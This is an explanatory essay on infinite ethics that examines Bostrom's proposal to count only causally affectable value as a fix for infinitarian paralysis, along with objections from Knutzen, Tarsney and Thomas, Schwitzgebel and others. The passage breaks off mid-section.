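# Counting only causally affectable value as a fix for infinitarian paralysis

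## How would counting only affectable value escape paralysis in an infinite universe?

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds containing infinitely much good or bad. Its central problem concerns aggregative consequentialism, which judges acts by their effect on the total value of the world, calculated by adding up the values of its parts. Classical utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, is the familiar example. If the total is infinite or undefined, no human act appears to change it, so ending a famine comes out no better than starting one. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this infinitarian paralysis. He examines and rejects one proposed solution, which is to count only the value that an agent can causally affect.

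### Why a finite improvement disappears

A value location is any part of the world that carries value. Depending on the theory, it may be a person, a life, an experience or a region of space and time. Suppose the locations are a million people, each with a well-being of 1. Raising one person's well-being to 2 raises the total from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001. The gain is a tiny share of the total, but an aggregative theory ranks acts by the size of the gain, not its share. A very large universe therefore does not by itself make human acts trivial.

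Now suppose there are infinitely many people at 1. The total is infinite both before and after the one person gains. As Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite*, the number system normally used for such sums has only one positive infinite value, so all infinitely valuable things tie. The totals also tie if we use Cantor's cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, because adding one member to an infinite set doesn't change its cardinal number.

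Any realistic infinite world would also contain infinitely much that is bad. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount, infinitely many locations are worth at least that much and infinitely many are worth at most minus that much. The fixed amount ensures that the good and the bad each add up to infinity, since infinitely many values can have a finite total if they shrink fast enough, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.

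In a canonically infinite world, the total value is undefined. Suppose infinitely many locations are worth *k* and infinitely many are worth −*k*. If we group them as (*k* + *k* − *k*) + (*k* + *k* − *k*) + …, every bracket equals *k* and the sum grows to plus infinity. If we group them as (*k* − *k* − *k*) + (*k* − *k* − *k*) + …, every bracket equals −*k* and the sum falls to minus infinity. Both groupings use infinitely many terms of each kind, and nothing in the idea of a total favours one over the other. An act that adds one unit of value somewhere replaces one undefined total with another, and, as Wilkinson writes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, "one undefined sum is no greater than another".

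The problem also affects theories other than utilitarianism. Bostrom argues that we can no more change average well-being in such a world than total well-being, and that views giving extra weight to the worst off face the same difficulty. If a theory combines special obligations with concern for overall well-being, that concern can no longer guide choices. Someone can decline Pascal's wager by saying that they do not want heaven infinitely much, but aggregationists cannot similarly deny that infinite values are at stake. They hold that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, and infinitely many parts above a fixed positive level have an infinite sum.

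This problem matters because the universe is not known to be finite. On the standard Big Bang model with the simplest topology, a flat or open universe is spatially infinite, and Bostrom notes that the data favour one of those two. (The *observable* universe, the part from which signals could have reached us, is finite.) Inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of extremely fast expansion, provides a further argument. According to Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, inflation in practically all models never stops everywhere, because the regions still inflating grow faster than they decay. A region where it has stopped, such as ours, is infinite in volume as seen from inside. Quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct histories in a finite region, so with probability 1 every physically possible history, happy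 or wretched, occurs infinitely often.

Infinite time would have the same effect as infinite space. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Meacham observes that, according to many physical theories, a sentient individual has some tiny chance of forming in any reasonably sized region per unit of time. If time never ends, infinitely many will form.

None of this cosmology is settled, but the paralysis arises anyway. Agents who are unsure what the world is like weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and if even one outcome with a probability above zero has an undefined value, the total is undefined too.

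### What a repair may change, and what it must achieve

Bostrom divides an ethical theory into four rules to see where it could be fixed. The value rule specifies what kinds of thing are good or bad and by how much. It has no default, since hedonists, preference utilitarians and others specify it differently. The domain rule specifies which values to add up, by default all those in the cosmos. The aggregation rule specifies how to add them, by default with ordinary cardinal arithmetic. The selection rule uses the result to determine what one ought to do, by default to perform an act that maximizes the expected value of the world.

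Changing the value rule is not promising, because any plausible kind of good or bad occurs infinitely often in a canonically infinite world. That leaves the other three rules. Counting only affectable value changes the domain rule and keeps the rest of the theory. Other proposals change the aggregation rule instead.

Bostrom sets four tests for any such change. It must resolve the paralysis, so that not all acts come out equal. It should avoid fanaticism, in which any chance of an infinite good or bad, however small, outweighs every finite consideration. It should keep the spirit of aggregative consequentialism, since a repair that gives up the intuitions behind the theory in effect gives up the theory. And it should not distort moral deliberation in subtler ways, as could happen if agents ignored every possibility involving infinite value.

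Standards differ on how widely a theory must pass these tests. Under the strictest, a sufficiently implausible verdict in a single possible case refutes the theory, even if the case is physically impossible. A more lenient standard requires sensible verdicts in realistic cases, including all those that people have a non-trivial chance of meeting. The most lenient requires only that the theory normally avoid perverse advice in the cases people are most likely to meet. The unmodified theory fails even the most lenient standard, because everyone who acts should give some probability to living in a canonically infinite world.

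### Discounting by distance

Bostrom considers two ways of changing the domain rule. One, which he quickly dismisses, gives value less weight the further it lies from the agent in space and time. Suppose each person in an endless row has a value of 1 and counts for half as much as the person before. The total is then 2, and helping any of them changes it.

The moral objection is that distance seems irrelevant. Many philosophers distrust discounting for time as a basic principle, and discounting for space seems absurd to most people. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's remark that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts "at some rate n percent per yard".

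The mathematical objection is at least as damaging, because for any discount rate there is a possible world in which values grow fast enough to make the total infinite again. If well-being triples from each person to the next while the weight halves, for example, each person contributes one and a half times as much as the last. The only sure protection is a weight that drops to zero at some finite distance, so that nothing beyond it matters, and Bostrom regards that as a travesty of the theory. Even this would fail if a single location could hold infinite value.

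He also considers a view similar to discounting, in which each extra unit of well-being adds less to the value of the world the more well-being there already is, much as extra income matters less to the rich. The value of the world then stays finite, but the amounts of good and bad that determine it are still infinite, so no one can change that value.

### The causal domain rule

The other change is the causal domain rule, under which agents "maximize the expected goodness of the causal consequences of our acts" rather than the expected value of the world. Bostrom illustrates it with a line of people, endless in both directions, in which happy people at +1 alternate with unhappy people at −1. The agent can raise one of them, p3, from 1 to 2, or leave things as they are.

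| | … | p0 | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | p6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help p3 | … | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | … |
| Do nothing | … | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | … |
| Difference | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both worlds are canonically infinite, so both totals are undefined and the unmodified theory gives no reason to prefer either act. But the agent can affect only p3, where the two acts differ by exactly 1, so under the causal domain rule the agent ought to help.

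Whether this works outside the example depends on how far our causal influence extends, and physics suggests that its reach is finite. According to relativity, an act can affect only its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal could reach without exceeding the speed of light. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, add that the universe appears to be heading for heat death, a state too uniform to support life as we know it. Together, these limits would leave only finitely much value within our reach, even in an infinite universe. Bostrom also mentions evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which may cut us off from all but a small finite part of the cosmos within a few billion years. Tarsney and Wilkinson judge the case for infinitely many value locations in our causal future to be much weaker than the case for infinitely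 many in the universe as a whole.

Under this approach, the agent should help p3 even though doing so does not raise the value of the world, and many see this as abandoning the impartial point of view. The approach also depends on a contingent fact about physics, so it cannot meet the strictest of Bostrom's standards.

### Three things the rule might count

"Count only what you can affect" could mean adding up all the value in the region an agent can reach (the regional total), adding up the value of what an act brings about (the consequence total), or comparing two acts by the difference between what they bring about (the difference). Bostrom's wording shifts among these, from the goodness of causal consequences, to evaluating "the changes we can bring about", and later to restricting the domain to the future light cone.

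For an additive theory with a finite reach, the choice makes no practical odds. Let *u* be the combined value of everything in the region that stays the same whichever act the agent chooses, and let *D*(*a*) be the combined value, under act *a*, of everything there that depends on the choice. The regional total for *a* is *u* + *D*(*a*), and for a rival act *b* it is *u* + *D*(*b*). Subtract one from the other and *u* cancels, leaving *D*(*a*) − *D*(*b*). But *D*(*a*) and *D*(*b*) are the consequence totals, and the gap between them is the difference. All three readings rank the acts alike, and by the same margin. (Some people would measure consequences from a baseline, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. The baseline cancels too.)

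In Bostrom's example, suppose that the agent's region runs from p1 to p5. The regional total is 2 if the agent helps and 1 otherwise, and so is the consequence total, which here is just the well-being of p3. Helping therefore raises both totals by 1. If the region runs from p0 to p6 instead, the regional totals become 0 and −1, but the difference is still 1.

The cancelling step needs the theory to be additive. Suppose an average utilitarian must create either one person at welfare level 10 or three people at level 8, in a region that also contains one unaffected person at level 0. Creating three people is better if the average covers the whole region (6 against 5), but creating one is better if it covers only the newcomers (10 against 8). An average utilitarian therefore has to say which people go into the average. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) call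 a theory separable if a population common to both options never affects how it ranks them. Additive theories are separable and average utilitarianism is not. When discussing non-separable theories, they use the regional form of the causal domain rule, which applies the correct theory of value only to populations that might exist in the agent's future light cone.

Even for additive theories, the readings also give different results when the reachable region holds infinite value. Suppose that the people in Bostrom's line live one after another forever inside the agent's future light cone, and that the agent can still change only p3. Both regional totals are now undefined, as the totals for the whole world were, so the paralysis returns. The difference, however, is still 1. Our own causal future might contain infinite value too. On some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations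 keep producing minds forever after heat death, and Tarsney and Wilkinson consider this the most plausible way for it to happen. Those minds would prevent a rule that adds up everything in the light cone from comparing acts, even if nobody could do anything for them.

The consequence total survives that case, since the unchanged people are not consequences of the act, but it fails in another. Suppose an agent can found a settlement that will last for ever with everyone in it at 1, or found the same settlement with its first inhabitant at 2, or found nothing. Each of the two foundings brings about infinite value, so their consequence totals tie. The difference between them is 1, in favour of the second. Peter Vallentyne's *Utilitarianism and infinite utility* (1993) describes a worry of this kind about traditional act utilitarianism, which permits an act if it produces as much utility as any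 alternative. If the future is infinitely long and most acts produce infinite utility, most acts are permissible. (Vallentyne goes on to argue that infinite futures pose no major problem for utilitarians.)

The difference is therefore the most robust of the three, and later writers have developed it separately. Meacham's simplest case has infinitely many babies, each at value 2 because each has some candy. Stealing from the first baby lowers that baby to 1. Neither outcome has a defined sum, but the difference is 1 for the first baby and 0 for each of the others, so leaving the candy alone is better by 1. The method assumes that each location in one outcome has a counterpart in the other. This is easy to establish when the same people exist in both outcomes, but otherwise it takes further argument.

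Taking differences also removes the need to draw a boundary. As Wilkinson observes, an agent's possible outcomes all contain the same events outside the agent's causal future, so every location there contributes zero to the difference. Knobe and his co-authors make a similar distinction between two aims. A person troubled by infinite happiness elsewhere might settle for adding some happiness without taking any away, which requires no boundary, or for raising the quantity of happiness "around here", which does require one.

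### The link to causal decision theory

Bostrom presents the rule as an application of causal decision theory, on which agents should judge an act by what it would bring about. On evidential decision theory, they should instead judge it by how good they would expect the world to be on learning that they had performed it. The two theories usually recommend the same act. The textbook exception is Newcomb's problem, in which a choice is evidence about something that a predictor has already settled and that the choice cannot influence. In a note, Bostrom adds that the theories can also disagree in infinite worlds that contain nothing like Newcomb's problem, and that the standard formal versions of causal decision theory, such as David Lewis's, obscure this because they were not designed for infinite cases.

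In its usual form, causal decision theory still assigns a value to each whole outcome and changes only the probabilities that multiply it. Meacham's formula for expected utility, which allows either causal or evidential probabilities, sums every contribution to value in the outcome. If that sum is undefined, using causal probabilities does not help. Evaluating the changes an agent makes, rather than the worlds that result, is the further step that avoids paralysis. Bostrom identifies this step as his own interpretation of the theory.

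The restriction to causal effects matters because an agent's choice can also be evidence about what happens elsewhere. In the universe Knobe and colleagues describe, every agent has infinitely many exact duplicates, and an agent's choice is evidence about what most of them will choose. Their example is a novelist deciding whether to work or watch television, and they assume causal decision theory so that the novelist need not try to influence how often distant counterparts work. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* also separates causal from acausal ways of influencing infinitely many value locations. Suppose that p3 has infinitely many counterparts, each beside a helper who reasons just as the agent does. Counting what the agent's decision is evidence for could then credit it with improvements in infinitely many places, while counting only its causal effects credits it with an improvement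 of 1.

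## Is it arbitrary to leave out value that an agent cannot affect?

Much of the appeal of aggregative theories comes from counting everyone, wherever and whenever they live. Bostrom therefore asks for a rationale for any limit on the domain, and warns that a completely arbitrary one would destroy the theory's intuitive support. He calls the causal domain rule itself "quite agreeable" and objects that it fits badly with aggregative consequentialism, not that it is arbitrary. He does call another proposal, infinity shades, "ad hoc", both alone and in combination with the causal rule. Infinity shades ignores all possibilities involving infinite value.

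There is a good reason to treat the two proposals differently, which is that infinity shades is an exemption for infinite cases only, while the causal domain rule also applies in finite worlds. In those worlds the rule does not change how an additive theory ranks options, because the value an agent cannot affect adds the same finite amount to each. The rule also has an advantage over discounting by distance, because it never excludes people the agent can help, as a cut-off at a million light years could.

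### Doing good without improving the world

In Bostrom's endless line of people, the agent ought to help p3 despite being certain that this has no effect on the total value of the world. He regards this as a liability from the aggregative consequentialist's standpoint. (Some later writers deny that there is any such liability, because they compare worlds by their differences and so conclude that the world does become better.)

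The verdict isn't strange outside consequentialism, since one may owe p3 help simply because p3 needs it. But aggregative consequentialists hold that we should help people because their welfare is part of the value of the world, which we ought to increase. This explanation is incomplete under the causal rule, because p3's gain doesn't imply anything about the value of the world.

Bostrom thinks the causal rule compromises the spirit of aggregative consequentialism to some degree. Enright (2025), in *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate*, goes further and writes that restricting ethics to the regions we can influence arguably rejects the theory entirely. Bostrom's view seems closer to the truth. He defines consequentialism loosely, as the idea that the rightness of an act somehow depends on whether its consequences increase or decrease value, and the causal rule satisfies that definition.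 The rule gives up only the further claim that the value that matters is the value of the whole world.

Enright also reports a complaint by Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, that the restriction is more a gesture towards a criticism than a worked-out view. According to Meacham, Arntzenius allows that our limited reach eases the problem somewhat, since most agents like us expect to affect only people in a finite region. Meacham replies that this doesn't help if there are infinitely many people at welfare level 1 and the agent can raise just one of them to 2 by giving them chocolate, since the expected utility seems infinite either way. Arntzenius's complaint seems fair as far as it goes, because our limited reach does not settle whether to add up the reachable region, the consequences or the differences, or why the total should determine what we ought to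 do.

### Is unreachable value irrelevant to decisions?

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) answer that last question in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* They take choice to be the central question of ethics, and hold that "value" has no meaning outside a comparison or a decision. Saying that one state of the world has a higher value than another means that someone choosing between them would choose the first. On this view, the value of a moral decision depends only on its impact, which they argue on physical grounds is finite. They think Bostrom's problem arises only because he assumes that physically inaccessible value is morally relevant.

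This argument could support the claim either that happiness and misery we cannot affect have no value, or that they have value but we may leave them out when choosing.

The claim about value is very hard to accept. The past lies outside everyone's future light cone, so a famine would cease to be bad once it was over. It would have had negative value for people who could have prevented it but no value for their grandchildren, so the world would have no single value that was the same for everybody. The claim also doesn't follow from Sandberg and Manheim's account of value, because they consider any choices that could be made, including ones that nobody makes. If a hypothetical choice is enough to give things value, distant misery is bad, since anyone who could choose between it and distant happiness would choose the happiness.

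One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. They argue that nobody can affect the minds that random fluctuations might produce after heat death, so the value of those minds is largely irrelevant to decisions. But they make an exception for acts that could destroy spacetime, for instance by making the vacuum collapse into a lower-energy state. Whether such an act would be good or bad could depend on whether those later lives would be good or bad, so an agent must be able to evaluate the lives before deciding whether to prevent them.

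The claim about method is more plausible, but the fact that we cannot affect something is not enough to support it. When an average utilitarian chooses between creating one person at 10 and three people at 8, the existence of a single other person at 0 reverses the ranking, even though the agent cannot affect that person.

For an additive theory in a finite world, unaffected people are irrelevant because their combined value *u* cancels when we compare acts. In a canonically infinite world, *u* is undefined, so we cannot subtract it. Under the unmodified theory, unreachable value matters a great deal to the decision because it makes all the acts equal in value. Anyone who says that unreachable value cannot bear on any decision is assuming the causal domain rule rather than arguing for it.

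Still, the finite case gives some reason for the rule. In a finite world, however large the population, unaffected value makes no difference to how an additive theory ranks acts. It would be odd if that value became decisive once there was infinitely much of it. Extending the finite case in this way isn't a proof, but it is probably enough to show that the rule isn't arbitrary.

Adopting the causal rule purely as a method of deciding doesn't remove the tension with aggregative consequentialism, though. Bostrom considers a related proposal, in which ethics only ranks worlds by their goodness and decision theory determines how to choose. He rejects it, arguing that the difficulty comes from the ethical claim that values add up, so a failure to solve it counts against aggregative ethics. Similarly, someone who uses the causal rule only to make decisions still has a theory of value with undefined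 totals, and must justify the rule on some other basis.

### The "Every History" challenge

One possible source is the thought that the value of the whole universe is the wrong thing to aim at. Knutzen's *Every History* takes up the idea, familiar from Knobe and colleagues, that every physically possible finite history happens somewhere in an infinite universe, and argues that nothing we do affects which histories happen. Suppose Ayumi needs help and you can easily provide it. Somewhere a duplicate of you is declining to help a duplicate of Ayumi. If your duplicates help two-thirds of the time, the laws of physics determine this proportion, and your choice doesn't shift it. Your choice determines which kind of history you are in but doesn't change the whole collection of histories.

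Knutzen infers that a duty to promote value in the universe as a whole demands the impossible. For the duty to make sense, it must be to promote value "around here", where "here" may be as large as the entire region we could affect. The argument applies to any moral theory with a duty of beneficence, consequentialist or not. It also supports something like the causal domain rule without relying on undefined sums, since Knutzen takes no position on how to aggregate value in infinite worlds.

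Many consequentialists will find this rationale uncomfortable, however. Knutzen directs the argument against impersonal consequentialism, which evaluates everything from what Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. Knutzen grants that some principle of aggregation may show that helping Ayumi is best, but asks why someone concerned only with the whole should care which history they are in. The same question arises about human extinction. Humanity dies out in the Pleistocene in some histories and lasts for billions of years in others, so from the point of view of the universe it is unclear why it should matter whether humanity in our history dies out in the 22nd century or the 567th.

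Non-consequentialists can say that we owe people respect wherever we meet them, or that a father has reason to comfort his own daughter whatever is happening to her duplicates. Knutzen thinks consequentialists could adopt a local perspective too, and does not regard the challenge as decisive. But a consequentialist who adopts a local perspective gives up the impartial standpoint, which is much of what Bostrom wanted a repair to preserve.

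Philosophers had a similar argument about David Lewis's modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as our own. Robert Adams objected that it would make our acts ethically irrelevant, since the same worlds exist whatever we do. Lewis replied that many of our values are indexical: they refer to *our* world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's location. Bostrom mentions this exchange in a note, where he calls some of the possible changes to the domain rule "indexicalizing maneuvers" and cites Mark Heller's argument that Lewis's reply is not fully successful. The reply is also harder to use for light cones, because no two people have exactly the same future light cone, whereas everyone we could ever meet shares our world.

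The weakest point in Knutzen's argument is the step from "the same kinds of history occur" to "the moral quality of the whole is the same". Enright gives the example of an endless row of people with welfare levels 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …. Raising every third person by 1 changes the row to 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, …. Infinitely many people gain and nobody loses, so the new world is better according to the strong Pareto principle, which ranks one world above another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. But each world contains infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so everyone in the first can be paired with someone at the same level in the second. The two worlds are therefore equally good according to strong anonymity, on which it matters only how many people are at each welfare level, not who they are.

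Knutzen's claim that we are powerless is plausible if the pattern is all that matters. But Enright reports that most authors would rather reject strong anonymity than strong Pareto, and anyone who rejects strong anonymity can reply that Ayumi is better off and nobody is worse off, however many duplicates she has.

### Improving one's own light cone

Tarsney and Thomas object to the restriction more directly. They argue that we plainly have a strong reason to perform an act that would make the world better, but no such obvious reason to perform one that would improve the agent's future light cone while making the world as a whole worse. They trace the point to the philosopher C. D. Broad, writing in 1914.

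Average utilitarianism easily produces such a conflict. Suppose nine people at welfare level 10 live outside the agent's light cone and one person at level 0 lives inside it. Adding a person at level 5 inside raises the average there from 0 to 2.5, but lowers the average for the world from 9 to about 8.6. On an additive theory this can't happen in a finite world, since any gain in the light cone is an equal gain for the world. In an infinite world the total may be undefined before and after, so the agent can improve the light cone without improving the world. This is the liability that Bostrom described. Tarsney and Thomas's objection is therefore strongest against non-additive theories.

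They also consider a psychological motive for the restriction. People tend to care more about future events than about otherwise equivalent past ones, and recent studies suggest that this preference extends to events in other people's lives. But philosophers have had great difficulty justifying it. Even if it were justified, it would only partly support the restriction, because an agent's future light cone also excludes distant places in the present and much of their future.

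### Two agents with the same theory

A further objection concerns agents who apply the restriction at different times. Tarsney and Thomas imagine two agents, A and B, who each try to maximize average welfare in their own future light cone. A acts first and must create one of two populations:

- X is one person at level 0, who dies before B acts.
- Y is one person at level −1, who is alive after B acts.

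B then chooses between Z (three people at level 5) and W (one person at level 6). Nobody else exists, and both agents know all this.

| Outcome | Welfare levels A counts | Average for A | Welfare levels B counts | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Z | 0, 5, 5, 5 | 3.75 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| X + W | 0, 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Y + Z | −1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 | −1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 |
| Y + W | −1, 6 | 2.5 | −1, 6 | 2.5 |

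If A chooses X, that person is in the past by the time B acts, so B leaves them out, compares 5 for Z with 6 for W, and chooses W. If A chooses Y, B has to include someone at −1, who lowers the average less in a larger group. B then compares 3.5 for Z with 2.5 for W and chooses Z. A can predict this, so A chooses Y, because Y + Z is worth 3.5 to A and X + W is worth only 3.

The result is Y + Z, although both agents rank X + Z higher (3.75 against 3.5 for A, and 5 against 3.5 for B). They cannot get X + Z because B would switch to W once A had chosen X. A has therefore created a person with a bad life rather than a neutral one, only to influence B's calculation. Tarsney and Thomas, who credit the argument essentially to Wlodek Rabinowicz (1989), conclude more generally that earlier agents of this kind have an incentive to accept some loss of welfare to move events into the future light cones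 of later agents.

Averaging alone doesn't cause the problem. If both agents averaged over the whole world, B would still count the person at 0 after A chose X, so B would compare 3.75 with 3 and choose Z. A would therefore choose X, and the outcome would be X + Z.

Additive theories avoid this problem even with the restriction, provided that the sums are finite. For a total utilitarian, Z is worth 15 and W is worth 6. Including the person at −1 lowers these to 14 and 5, but the gap is still 9, so B chooses Z whatever A has done, and A chooses X. B's future light cone lies inside A's, so A counts everyone B counts. B can no longer affect the other people A counts, so they add the same amount to A's evaluation of each of B's options, and the two agents always agree on what B should do. With averages they can disagree, because including those people can change which option has the higher average.

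The objection therefore does not undermine the causal domain rule for the additive theories that Bostrom mainly has in mind. It matters to average utilitarians, who also risk paralysis in infinite worlds and might want to adopt the rule. Tarsney and Thomas let readers judge how unwelcome the conflict is. They note that the same inconsistency can arise for a single agent at different times, though the agent may be able to avoid it by making a plan and sticking to it.

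Average utilitarians may also gain little from the restriction. In a very large population of *N* individuals with average welfare *m*, adding someone at level *w* changes the average by roughly (*w* − *m*)/*N*. Ranking small additions by their effect on the average is then almost the same as adding up *w* − *m* for each newcomer, which is an additive theory. One reason for average utilitarians to ignore everything outside the light cone is to keep their view distinct from such a theory. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that the light cone also contains huge populations that most of our choices hardly affect. They suggest that the next century alone might include 10<sup>13</sup> wild mammals and 10<sup>16</sup> wild vertebrates. Our choices may change which of these animals are born, but will have little effect on how many there are at each level of welfare.

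## What happens if an agent might affect infinitely much?

The causal domain rule prevents paralysis only if agents can be certain that they can affect only finitely much. Current physics makes this likely but not certain, which is the basis of Bostrom's main objection. He argues that a reasonable agent should give some probability above zero to relativity or modern cosmology being wrong. If he is right, the rule fails in our actual situation, and so it doesn't meet even the most lenient standard for a moral theory.

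### One scenario is enough

An agent calculates the expected value of the changes an act would make by multiplying the value of the changes in each possible scenario by that scenario's probability, then adding up the results. Suppose that in one scenario the act changes infinitely many locations, each by at least some fixed amount. If all the changes are improvements, they add up to infinity. If infinitely many are improvements and infinitely many are losses, the sum is undefined. Multiplying either sum by a tiny probability doesn't make it finite, and neither does adding the finite values from every other scenario. Bostrom adds in a note that a single undefined term makes the whole expectation undefined.

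In a made-up example, act A will certainly save one life and act B will certainly save a thousand, with each life worth 1. An act may also have a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting infinitely many other people.

| What the one-in-a-billion chance involves | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite benefit, from either act | 1 + 10<sup>−9</sup> × ∞ = ∞ | 1,000 + 10<sup>−9</sup> × ∞ = ∞ | Tie |
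| Infinite benefit and infinite harm, from either act | Undefined | Undefined | No comparison |
| Infinite benefit, from A only | 1 + 10<sup>−9</sup> × ∞ = ∞ | 1,000 | A wins |

When both acts have a chance of infinite benefit, the agent is paralysed again. B saves 999 more people, but this no longer counts in its favour. Even raising B's chance from one in a billion to one in two would leave the acts tied, because half of infinity is still infinity.

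When only A has the chance, the result is fanaticism. The acts are no longer tied, but A ranks above B only because of a remote possibility, and it still would if B saved a trillion lives. Carlsmith gives a starker example in *On infinite ethics*. Everyone in a finite world is miserable, and a blue button would certainly turn it into a utopia lasting trillions of years. A red button might produce an endless utopia instead, but the odds against it are Graham's number to one, and that number is too large to write out in digits. Pressing red has the higher expected value, and still would if it also tortured a vast number of kittens, or if the infinite prize were a single, slightly happy lizard floating in space for eternity.

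It seems unreasonable for agents to try to escape the problem by giving such scenarios a probability of exactly zero. Whether the scenarios are real is a question about physics, and as Carlsmith points out, a probability of zero would mean ruling out in advance ever getting evidence for them.

Comparing acts by the difference between them helps in some cases. If the same people would receive the infinite benefit, in the same amounts and with the same probability, whichever act the agent chose, the benefit cancels and B is better by 999. But if A would benefit one infinite group and B another, the difference contains infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so it is undefined. If only A has a chance of producing an infinite benefit, the difference is infinite in A's favour. The objection therefore still applies to this version of the rule, but in fewer cases than to the others.

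### Fixing the domain as the light cone

Bostrom considers repairing the rule by stipulating that agents should count only value in their future light cone, even if it turned out that they could affect things outside it. The calculation would then exclude scenarios in which influence travels faster than light.

One problem is that faster-than-light influence would matter morally if it existed. Imagine engineers build a transmitter that could warn a planet outside our light cone of a coming disaster. The repaired rule would give us no reason to use it, even if we were almost sure it would work. Bostrom thinks it is plainly wrong to ignore such effects when they are likely. The repair also undermines the rule's rationale, which was that agents should attend to what they can affect. The light cone mattered only because it seemed to mark the limit of what they can affect.

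The other problem is that our future light cone may contain infinitely many locations that we can influence. Bostrom mentions two kinds of universe where this could happen even if nothing travels faster than light: a spatially infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, and a steady-state universe, in which new matter keeps forming as space expands, so the density of matter never falls.

Bostrom acknowledges in a note that the evidence for accelerating expansion (a positive cosmological constant) makes it less probable that an agent can affect infinitely much. But the objection requires only a probability above zero, so this evidence weakens his examples but not his argument. Shrinking the domain further, to some fixed finite region, would not help either, because that would be the arbitrary cut-off he rejected when discussing discounting by distance.

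### How one act could have infinitely many effects

Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss more recent proposals. Under some hypotheses about multiple universes, such as the physicist Lee Smolin's "cosmological natural selection", events in one universe affect others, so our influence might outlast the heat death of our universe. Our descendants might even be able to create new universes deliberately. Another idea is that a future civilization could perform infinitely many computations in a finite time and space, and use them to simulate infinitely many minds.

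The remaining possibility involves Boltzmann brains, minds that random fluctuations might produce after heat death. Our acts could alter when and how these fluctuations occur, because even slight changes in gravity or electric fields can affect them. Tarsney and Wilkinson find this the most plausible of these hypotheses, but they stress that none of them is established physics.

Tarsney and Wilkinson cite the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the endless fluctuations in that scenario may themselves be a reason to reject the cosmological models that imply them. If Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, people who accept such a model should suspect that they are Boltzmann brains themselves, with false memories of the evidence for it.

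The less plausible scenarios matter more for what we should do, because they would let us predictably affect infinitely many lives. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive this century also makes it more likely that someone will one day create universes or run endless simulations. But it is hard to see how anyone could have evidence that one act would lead to happier Boltzmann brains than another. Someone who counts only predictable effects could therefore ignore Boltzmann brains, but the causal domain rule as Bostrom states it covers all causal consequences.

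Eric Schwitzgebel argues that our ordinary acts probably have infinitely many consequences. He first presented the idea in a blog post, *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021), and developed it with Jacob Barandes in a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World*. When you raise your hand, some of the light it reflects escapes into space. Eventually a photon strikes something, perhaps a speck of dust or a black hole, and changes it slightly. That object then affects other things differently, and so on without end.

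If the universe lasts forever and keeps producing new galaxies, these ripples will reach some of them. Schwitzgebel's *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* (2023) describes a photon that gives a distant telescope just enough energy to trigger an alert. The alert leads an astronomer to publish a paper and win a prize, and different children are born as a result. Such a chain is extremely improbable in any one region, but given infinite time it will happen somewhere, as will every other kind of event with a probability above zero. In this weak sense of "cause", raising your hand causes infinitely many deaths and prevents infinitely many others, and so does keeping it still.

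Schwitzgebel calls this cosmology speculative but also the most straightforward extension of current theory. It requires both endless time and that the effects of our actions never die out. He describes an alternative in which time is infinite but our influence is finite, because the universe collapses and begins again in the same way regardless of what anyone did before.

If the ripples do continue, total consequences can't be used to compare acts. Schwitzgebel compares giving a large sum to a good charity with burning the money to set fire to a neighbour's house. Let *m* and *n* be the short-term values of the two acts. Their totals are *m* + ∞ − ∞ and *n* + ∞ − ∞, and both are undefined. Being nearly sure that the cosmology is false doesn't help. If an agent is 99.99 per cent confident that an act is worth some finite amount *k*, its expected value is 0.9999 × *k* + 0.0001 × (∞ − ∞), which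 is still undefined.

If good outweighs bad on large scales, as an optimist could suppose, each total is infinite and the acts tie. A more promising idea is that the distant good and bad effects balance, leaving only *m* and *n*. Schwitzgebel replies that random effects balance on average but not in total. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin 100 times, their numbers of heads typically differ by about 7. After a million tosses each, the ratio of their numbers will be much closer to 1, but the typical gap will have grown to about 700. The gap never settles at zero or any other value as the tosses continue.

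A reader of Schwitzgebel's later post *How Not to Calculate Utilities in an Infinite Universe* (2023) suggested another way to get a finite sum. Later events have more contributing causes, so each act's share of the responsibility shrinks over time. The shares might follow the pattern 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which has a finite total. Schwitzgebel answered that this might work for averages or ratios but not for sums. Dividing responsibility this way can also understate the difference an act makes. If the astronomer would not have won the prize had you kept your hand still, the whole prize depended on your act, however many other causes were also necessary.

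### The case for a finite limit

Sandberg and Manheim give the most detailed argument on the other side. They consider only a single universe that obeys physics as currently understood, and argue that a finite amount of value is accessible within it.

Their argument begins with space. Light has reached us from a region about 46.5 billion light-years in radius, but because the universe's expansion is accelerating, we could never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away, even at the speed of light. Whether this limit is permanent depends on the ratio of pressure to density in whatever dominates the expansion. If the ratio stays below −1/3, the matter we can ever reach is finite. They cite a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06.

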